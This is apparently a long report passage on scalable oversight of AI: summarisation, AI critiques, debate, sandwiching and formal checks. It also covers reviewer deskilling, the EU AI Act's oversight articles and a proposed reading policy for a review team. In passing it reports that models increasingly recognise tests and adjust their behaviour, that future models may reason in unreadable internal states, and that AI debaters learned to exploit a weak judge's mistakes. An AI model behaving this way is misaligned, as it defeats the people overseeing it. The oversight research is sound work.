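In Siddique's model, losing skilled reviewers does little damage when people only review work the AI has already done. Scalable oversight methods have the more ambitious aim of letting someone who knows less than a model judge its work correctly. If they succeed, the claim that oversight depends on expert knowledge becomes doubtful.

In a scalable oversight method, experts can judge the model's output, supply the correct answers used to test whether the method works, or audit an automated grader that has taken over the judging. A method that doesn't use expert judges may still need experts for the other two jobs.

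### Judging a book by summaries of its parts

In an early OpenAI experiment, people supervised a model that summarised books without reading the full books themselves. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 on books averaging more than 100,000 words. (This is a different Wu from the one behind the logic puzzles.) The model summarised short chunks of a book, then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, paid labellers chose the better of two outputs by comparing them only with the text the model had just condensed. Above the lowest level, they were therefore checking summaries against other summaries. Having them read whole books would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

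For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries. These ratings were significantly lower than those for any of the separate steps. Errors had built up from one step to the next. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller comparing this summary with the higher-level one built from it would have found nothing wrong.

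The labellers who hadn't read the books were still useful, because their ratings of the separate steps showed that the last version of the model was worse than the one before it, and the full-book test confirmed this. People can apparently compare two models without knowing the source, but only people who had read the books could show how far the finished summaries fell short. These readers needed to have read the book but didn't need expertise in literature, and someone who relies on summaries lacks that kind of firsthand knowledge.

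GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so those particular errors no longer occur. But the same arrangement recurs whenever a reviewer reads one summary of many agents' logs.

### Critiques written by AI

Another method gives the judge a list of flaws that an AI has found. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, found that some AI reviewers caught more critical flaws than human reviewers did. They also invented some flaws, about 3.6 percent of the total for one system and 16.2 percent for another, but all the invented flaws were minor. If that holds for safety reports, an overseer with little expertise could take a flaw marked critical seriously even if they couldn't have found it alone.

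The overseer may then pay less attention to anything the critic missed. A feasibility study described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors attend to. Siddique's model assumes much the same effect.

People can also audit the critics. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI-written reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. A second model looked for problems in the reviews, and the researchers then read every review it had flagged. But the second model wasn't given the papers, so it could pass a fluent review that got its paper wrong. Even with a model doing the first round of checking, finding out how often that happens takes people who know the field and have read the papers.

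### Debate before a human judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would let a judge settle a question they couldn't have answered alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early results were mixed. Short debates didn't help judges answer questions about long stories in 2022, but a 2023 experiment found a benefit when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see.

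Two newer experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge factual claims about the disease. They could question either two GPT-4o debaters or one adviser.

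Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 non-experts. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic, which helps to explain why some groups began below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
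|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped judges in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. How much debate helped in the second experiment is less certain than it appears from the table. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Guessing could easily produce 53 right answers out of 92. The judges who read a debate also started 10 points below those who had an adviser, so they had more room to improve.

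Voting raised accuracy further, but a group discussion after the debate did not. Several non-experts voting independently may therefore make up for some of what each one doesn't know, unless they have all read the same AI summary.

The results for a single adviser are more worrying for people who read summaries. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an overseer deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in this single-adviser setup, known as consultancy. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who began with the right answer and met an adviser arguing for the wrong one ended with the right answer in only 49.3 percent of sessions. The figure was 39.5 percent for judges with mainstream views and 60.9 percent for sceptics, so a broadly accurate picture of the subject didn't protect people from a bad argument about a specific claim. These figures probably overstate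 the risk from an ordinary summary, because a summariser isn't normally told to argue for something false.

Neither experiment included expert judges, so they can't show how much accuracy an organisation would lose by letting its experts' knowledge fade. The direct test would be to have current experts, lapsed experts and newcomers judge the same debates.

An organisation could also replace human judges with AI ones, although the title of the paper by Carro and colleagues makes this sound like a poor idea. Debate had mixed effects on the models they tested. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Even Claude's lower score was well above anything the human judges achieved. The comparison is unfair to the people, because the researchers had chosen many of them for their false beliefs,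 but it suggests that a weaker model can be a better judge than a person who doesn't know the subject. Experts would then audit the AI judge.

### Sandwiching: experts at the end

Sandwiching is an experiment in which non-experts, with assistance, supervise a model and experts then grade the result. The name comes from choosing a model that is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. Until the non-experts think they have succeeded, they may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written.

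Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with the exam and story questions described earlier.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result from the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Assisted people's weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The "experts" on the stories were just people who had enough time to read them. Reading a story properly takes 15 to 30 minutes. Participants with only five minutes came much closer to these readers with an assistant than they did alone, but the assistant didn't replace reading. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant who seemed to be an exceptionally fast reader and scored 89 percent on the stories without help, well above the assisted average.

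Confidence was a poor guide to the remaining errors. When the group vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 88 percent of the time on the stories and 81 percent on the exams. Some participants accepted plausible but false statements because they didn't know enough about the subject and had few ways to check. They also saw the correct answer after each question, feedback that overseers rarely get.

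The model in this 2022 experiment is long out of date, but researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without enough software expertise guide a model as it writes the requirements for a product. An expert only evaluates the result.

### Judges who are supposed to know less

All of these methods are for judges who know less than the model. One could therefore argue that lost expertise matters little, since a reviewer who has forgotten half of what they knew should be no worse off than the non-experts in the experiments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes a version of this argument. In its method, models work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. The paper predicts that as AI outgrows human comprehension, good oversight will depend less on the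 judge's own scrutiny and more on the design of the procedure.

This objection has some experimental support. Non-experts improved both with debate and with an unreliable assistant. Carro and colleagues also cite research finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An expert who already knows the answer therefore gains nothing from the debate.

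A judge can gain a lot from an oversight method and still be less accurate than someone who knew more at the start. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who measured oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. The gap between overseer and system presumably also widens when the overseer loses knowledge. If so, these methods reduce the harm from lost expertise without removing it, and nobody seems to have measured how much harm remains.

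The objection also concerns work too difficult for the judge, but overseers may run out of time before they reach such work. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. A procedure for weak judges helps with that volume only if it also saves time, and the COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes per claim.

### Who knows whether the method worked?

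Defenders of expertise can reply that testing whether a method works requires people who know the right answers. Every experiment above relied on such people. Labellers read the 40 books, specialists wrote the exam questions, and experts checked the COVID-19 claims against journal articles. Without the experts' checks, Rahman and colleagues would have known that debate changed people's minds, but not whether it moved them closer to the truth.

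If the reply is right, an organisation needs some experts, though perhaps very few. A small team could test a method thoroughly, and hundreds of less knowledgeable reviewers could then use it. The team would have to repeat the tests as models improved, because a method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. This is a good reason to protect a small group's expertise, but it only weakly supports requiring every reviewer to read every system card.

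The reply will also stop holding on some subjects. The World Economic Forum article on oversight reports that people with relevant doctorates score about 65 percent on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94 percent. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Still, experts who do worse than a model can't check its answers from memory alone, and will need another way to establish what is true.

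### When a program can check the answer

Mathematics already has a way to check results without an expert. A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program to check every step, and neither fatigue nor fluent writing affects the check. A person who understands none of the proof can rely on the result, so the reply that experts are needed to grade the outcome largely fails for formal proofs.

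A person still has to read the formal statement and check that it matches what was meant. If a mathematician wants a proof about all whole numbers, but the formal statement accidentally covers only the even ones, the program will correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. This small but essential check takes some expertise, though usually far less than following the proof.

Software tests work similarly but provide weaker assurance, because they cover only the cases someone thought of. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

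Release decisions are harder still. In the invented report, a program could confirm that the testers did 1,400 runs and recorded no serious failure. It could also confirm that no run lasted more than an hour, if someone told it to check that. But a proof checker can't settle whether an hour of testing is enough for overnight jobs. The objection is therefore strong for mathematics, reasonable for well-specified code and weak for judging whether the evidence shows that a release is safe enough.

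Many tasks fall between formal proof and open judgement because a person can check an answer one step at a time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees for such tasks on two limits: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. In an invented example where both limits are 10 percent, a false claim passes one check at most 20 percent of the time and three independent checks at most 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). If reviewers lose knowledge and start to get 40 percent of checks wrong, the maximums rise to 50 percent and 12.5 percent. In practice, the result for three checks could be worse, because a person who misunderstands a check will probably make the same mistake each time.

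### Will technical checks make up for it?

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, examined how long today's monitoring will keep working. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. This matters because organisations may hope that automated monitoring will catch what less expert reviewers miss.

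Much current monitoring depends on how models happen to work. For example, many write out their reasoning in text that people and other models can read. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, refers to more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Future models might reason in internal states that nobody can read, which would remove one of the best sources of evidence. Already, leading models increasingly recognise when they are in a test and adjust their behaviour.

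These are mostly forecasts. In the report, "likely" means that its researchers see a 55 to 75 percent chance that a problem will become as severe as they describe before AI fully automates AI research. The experts disagreed on some important points, including whether hidden reasoning will replace text. In a personal comment, Taylor calls current oversight "pretty decent" and says people can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things.

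The study makes monitoring, one substitute for human expertise, look less dependable, though it didn't measure reviewers' skill or test whether summaries reduce it. If the forecast is right, monitoring will provide less information in the same years that reviewers may be losing knowledge, and UK AISI considers the newer techniques too immature to make up for the lost information. But more knowledgeable reviewers wouldn't solve the monitoring problem, because they couldn't read reasoning that a model never writes down.

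### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

The August 2026 position paper by Mitchell and colleagues argues that overseeing AI agents damages the overseers' abilities that the job requires. Agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and people who approve one request after another stop paying attention. Because the agent does the work, its overseer also gets less practice at looking for evidence and questioning conclusions, and gradually gets worse at both.

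The paper then describes a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which further weaken the next overseer's scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues did no new experiment. Their argument relies on other people's measurements, some of which don't test its conclusion directly. For example, they cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity, which doesn't establish that a safety reviewer will miss more errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on human oversight has mostly concerned conventional AI, not agents. The feedback loop is also a hypothesis, although one part of it has some support. Carro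 and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI debaters, trained with a weaker AI model as their judge, learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This is a good answer for someone supervising an agent in real time, but it is less convincing for someone reading an AI summary of a test report, who can stop, think and open the source, much as a search user can.

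They also respond to the view that well-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They argue that nobody has demonstrated alignment that reliable, and that regulations require oversight now.

### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act assumes a competent human overseer, at least for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, according to the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Under the fourth paragraph, which activeMind.legal reproduces, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias.

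Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that Article 26 makes deployers, the organisations that use the systems, responsible for assigning oversight to competent people.

Neither duty applies yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain both articles. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026, gives the new dates.

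| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which would give companies more detail on how to comply. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

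The World Economic Forum article argues that the Act treats the relationship between human competence and machine capability as stable. It says a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. That may be a little unfair to the drafters, since a deployer whose overseers no longer understand the system is arguably in breach of Article 26, even if they understood it when they started. But a regulator would need a way to detect that decline, and a three-year-old training certificate won't show it.

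Articles 14 and 26 also don't cover everyone who checks AI. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, so approving the release of a language model doesn't by itself bring a laboratory employee under either article. Employers will decide whether many of the reviewers who read system cards and risk reports keep their expertise.

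## Ways to use summaries and keep the expertise

If reviewers' expertise depends on their employers' choices, employers need to know which ways of using AI summaries preserve it. Researchers have tested several ways, but not on people who review AI systems, and they measured the results within about a day.

### Leaving part of the work to the reader

An AI tool can do part of a task and leave the rest to its user. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 students who found note-taking hard. Each student watched three lecture videos of about nine minutes and could drag AI text into their own notes. The AI supplied a raw transcript for one video, a short summary about every 15 seconds for another, and finished, structured notes every minute or two for the third.

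On a closed-book test immediately afterwards, students averaged 13.9 points with the short summaries, about 11.9 with the transcript and 10.3 with the finished notes. The finished notes still came last when students could consult their notes and revise their answers. Yet students preferred the finished notes. The short summaries took no extra time, since the video set the pace.

Students reworded 40 percent of the short summaries they used and 8 percent of the equivalent points from the finished notes, so they probably thought harder about the summaries. But the finished notes arrived later, after the lecturer had moved on, which may explain some of the gap. The study had no group without AI.

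Experiments with written documents gave a less encouraging result. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026), 32 people read six texts of about 500 words and attached three notes to each. The notes ranged from AI summaries of chosen passages, to summaries with blanks to fill in, to notes the readers wrote alone. Two hours later, people typically got four of six questions right for the text with AI summaries and five for each of the others. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). Follow-up experiments with a 24-hour delay or harder texts found no significant differences either.

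Reading with AI summaries took a median of 4.0 minutes and filling in blanks took 4.9. Every other kind of note took longer. The extra effort definitely took time and its benefit was uncertain, although a study with 32 people and six questions could easily miss a modest benefit. The margin-note results are a better guide for overseers than the live-lecture results, because someone reading a safety report can stop and go back, as readers of these texts could.

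In another of their experiments, 30 people either chose the passages for the AI to summarise or let the AI choose. Choosing the passages themselves took people 39 seconds longer and didn't improve their comprehension. But the AI's notes clustered near the start of the document, while people spread theirs more evenly. A reviewer who lets the AI choose could therefore miss an important paragraph late in a long document.

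### Telling people how much they hand over

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people used an AI assistant without changing its abilities. They had 704 adults practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more without AI. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave a full answer only on request. After each practice problem, some participants read three short remarks about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice next. Others earned fewer points when they asked for more help.

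The remarks roughly halved the odds that someone would request a full answer, mainly by interrupting the habit of requesting one after another. After requesting one full answer, people requested another on the next problem 56 percent of the time with the remarks and 70 percent without them. The points system had no clear effect on requests for full answers or on test scores.

People who saw the remarks also solved about five percentage points more of the final problems. That difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and people attempted the final problems immediately after practice. People who got the remarks without the points system scored 67 percent, compared with 65 percent for people who had practised without AI and 62 percent for people who had the assistant alone. The remarks may have prevented a small loss, but they didn't clearly make people better than practising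 without AI did.

A safety team could easily copy the idea. For example, it could send a reviewer a monthly message saying they had read 41 summaries and opened three of the sources. It is unclear whether that would change what overseers read.

### Answering before the AI does

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people pause before they accept an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

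| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

With the forcing designs, people regained a little under half of the accuracy they lost when the AI was wrong. Their accuracy across all the questions didn't improve, which implies that they did slightly worse when the AI was right. This tradeoff is reasonable for an overseer if wrongly approving a release does more harm than wrongly questioning one.

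The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds. But answering first also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought, and it matches the order that did best in Siddique's model, provided that managers allow enough time. It won't stop deference altogether, since doctors in the dermatology study gave up correct answers they had just written down.

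Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Many safety reviewers probably do, but a team shouldn't assume that all of them do.

The question a reviewer is asked matters too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people identified the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts significantly less often than people who considered changes. Neither group differed clearly from people who had no extra question. Reported effort was similar across groups.

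One of the paper's analyses seems to contradict this. It adjusts for differences between participants and reports that looking for assumptions lowered accuracy. But it also reverses which tasks people found hard, so the outcome was probably coded backwards. Participants thought the question about changes was more helpful, so a team that chose its review questions by popularity could choose the worse one.

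### Before the source or after it

*The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, Profeti and Pinzauti's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, tested when a reader should see the summary. It had only 36 participants, 24 of whom got AI summaries. They read three articles of about 1,300 words, with a summary of about 250 words available before, during or after reading. Participants took the tests soon after each article.

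| When readers saw the summary | Correct on facts in the summary | Correct on all questions | Free recall (out of 10) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 83% | 70% | 5.5 | 536 seconds |
| During reading | 57% | 53% | 5.5 | 532 seconds |
| After reading | 64% | 56% | 5.6 | 531 seconds |
| No summary | n/a | 51% | 5.4 | n/a |

Seeing the summary first helped readers recognise the facts in it without increasing total time. It made no meaningful difference to how well they recognised facts that appeared only in the article, and free recall hardly changed. In the invented test report, the one-hour cutoff appears only in the source, so this advantage wouldn't help a reviewer find it.

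Each summary also contained two false statements. Readers later chose the false version 53 percent of the time when their summary was in bullet points and 29 percent of the time when it was a paragraph. The size of this difference is very uncertain because each format had only about a dozen readers, but asking a model for paragraphs takes no extra effort.

Another reason to be careful about reading the summary first is that reviewers may believe they have set it aside when they haven't. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment where 278 people saw Amazon's AI summaries and customers' reviews of products in different orders. People said they preferred the customers' reviews, but they often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them.

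Whether to read a summary first therefore probably depends on why someone is reading. A summary is a good introduction for a reviewer who wants to learn a report's main points, but a reviewer who has to find what is wrong with the report should decide what it ought to contain before reading any summary of it.

### Practice without the tool

Airlines can schedule flights or simulator sessions without automation. The Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested could still fly by hand but had trouble navigating without the flight computer, so practising only hand-flying would mostly maintain the skill they had kept anyway.

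That study didn't compare practice schedules, so it doesn't show how much practice is enough for an airline or a safety team. The colonoscopy studies suggest that working without AI some of the time may not be enough. Doctors in the Polish clinics and the Japanese hospital all sometimes worked without it, and detection fell in Poland but not in Japan.

A reviewer can do the equivalent of navigating without the computer by reading a report's methods and results with AI switched off, then deciding what they support before reading the conclusion. This is an inference from pilots to readers, but the exercise at least gives reviewers practice in the judgement their job needs.

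### Planted errors

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, just as a reviewer whose summaries are nearly always sound rarely sees an error. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons and explosives into the X-rays of passengers' bags. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many countries require it, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Screeners learn immediately when they have caught a planted image. In the United States, those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

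Planted targets may also keep people alert. People tend to miss targets that rarely appear. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes four visual search experiments, which found that planted targets with feedback helped people find rare targets. The benefit may come from the feedback, or from planted targets making real ones seem more likely. It may not carry over to summaries, because finding a missing exclusion in a summary is very different from finding a gun in a suitcase.

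Planted errors have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some planted X-ray images contain visual flaws or implausible scenes, which could make the system less effective. Similarly, a clumsy sentence in an otherwise polished AI summary would be easy to recognise as planted.

Asking reviewers how well they are doing is not a reliable way to find out whether they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong without any warning. People were often highly confident even when they missed the errors that came without a warning. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the error but misread it.

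### A reading policy for a team of four

Suppose four reviewers receive 40 documents a month, averaging 100 pages each, and four of the documents support release decisions. At two minutes a page, reading every document once would take 133 hours, or about 33 hours a month per person. The policy below would take each person about 11 hours. All of these times are estimates.

| Practice | Minutes per person per month | What it rests on |
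|---|---|---|
| Read two documents in full, one behind a decision and one drawn at random | 400 | Inference |
| Read AI summaries of the other 38 | 190 | Evidence that short texts can teach main points; inference for safety reports |
| Write down expectations before opening each full document | 20 | Evidence that pausing first reduces deference; inference for reports |
| Recall each full document from memory, once on finishing and again a week later | 20 | Strong evidence for memory; inference for catching errors |
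| Review two summaries with planted errors | 20 | Airport practice and visual-search experiments; inference for text |
| Do a 90-minute session without AI every three months | 30 | Inference from pilots |

**Full reading.** One reviewer reads each document behind a decision in full, whatever its summary says. If reviewers opened only the documents whose summaries seemed worrying, they would miss problems that the summaries left out. The random draw is there for the same reason. In a year, the team would read 48 randomly chosen documents in full and could compare each with its summary. If none of the summaries had a serious omission, the team could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious omissions was below about 6 percent.

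Reviewers should rotate between subjects so that they don't all have the same gaps. Newcomers should read more documents in full and fewer summaries during their first months, because they have no earlier expertise to fall back on. Both suggestions are inferences.

**Writing first.** Before opening a document used to make a decision, the reviewer spends ten minutes listing the evidence that would justify the decision and the assumptions it would depend on. In the invented case, the list might include "tests as long as the overnight jobs". The reviewer then reads the report, writes a few sentences on what it supports, and only afterwards opens the AI summary or asks a model what they missed. Writing gives the reviewer a position of their own and a list to check. It isn't meant to improve memory, since students who wrote summaries remembered no more than students who studied the text again.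 The reviewer can read the AI summary first for the other 38 documents.

**Recall.** After closing a full document, the reviewer takes five minutes to write down what the testers did, what they left out and what result would have changed the conclusion. A week later they do it again and check both attempts against the source. The exercise skips the headline results because readers of a summary would probably remember those too. Practising recall reliably helps people retain material, but nobody has shown that it helps them notice when the next report fails to mention an exclusion.

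**Planted errors.** The team can adapt a procedure from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science. A colleague establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one error. For this team, that could mean deleting an exclusion, broadening a claim or changing a number. The colleague records the reviewer's verdict and how long it took, then tells the reviewer the answer. The colleague must reveal the error before anyone uses the summary for a real decision.

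A small team will need many months of scores to learn much from them. After ten months, each reviewer will have seen 20 planted errors. If the errors are equally hard, a reviewer who normally catches 80 percent has only about a 3 percent chance of catching 12 or fewer. A reviewer whose hit rate has fallen to 50 percent has an 87 percent chance, so a score of 12 or fewer is a useful warning sign. After five months and ten errors, a similarly strict threshold of five or fewer would reveal the same decline only 62 percent of the time. The team also has to count false alarms on sound summaries.

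**Unaided sessions.** A quarterly session shows what reviewers can do without AI, whereas planted errors in summaries show how they perform with their usual tools. Each reviewer gets a short report with known flaws. Two reviewers start with report A and get report B the next quarter, while the other two do the reverse, so that a harder report doesn't look like a loss of skill. The first session should take place before the team adopts the policy, to provide the baseline that the study of the Finnish accountants lacked. With four people, the sessions will reveal only large changes.

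**Real errors.** The team should also record mistakes that nobody planted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track which AI outputs people reviewed, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found and when. A defect found after a reviewer has approved the work is a miss. If those misses are mostly omissions while the planted errors are mostly wrong numbers, the team is testing the wrong skill and should change what it plants. If scores on planted-error and unaided tests hold steady for a couple of years and few real errors are found late, the team could try reading fewer documents in full.
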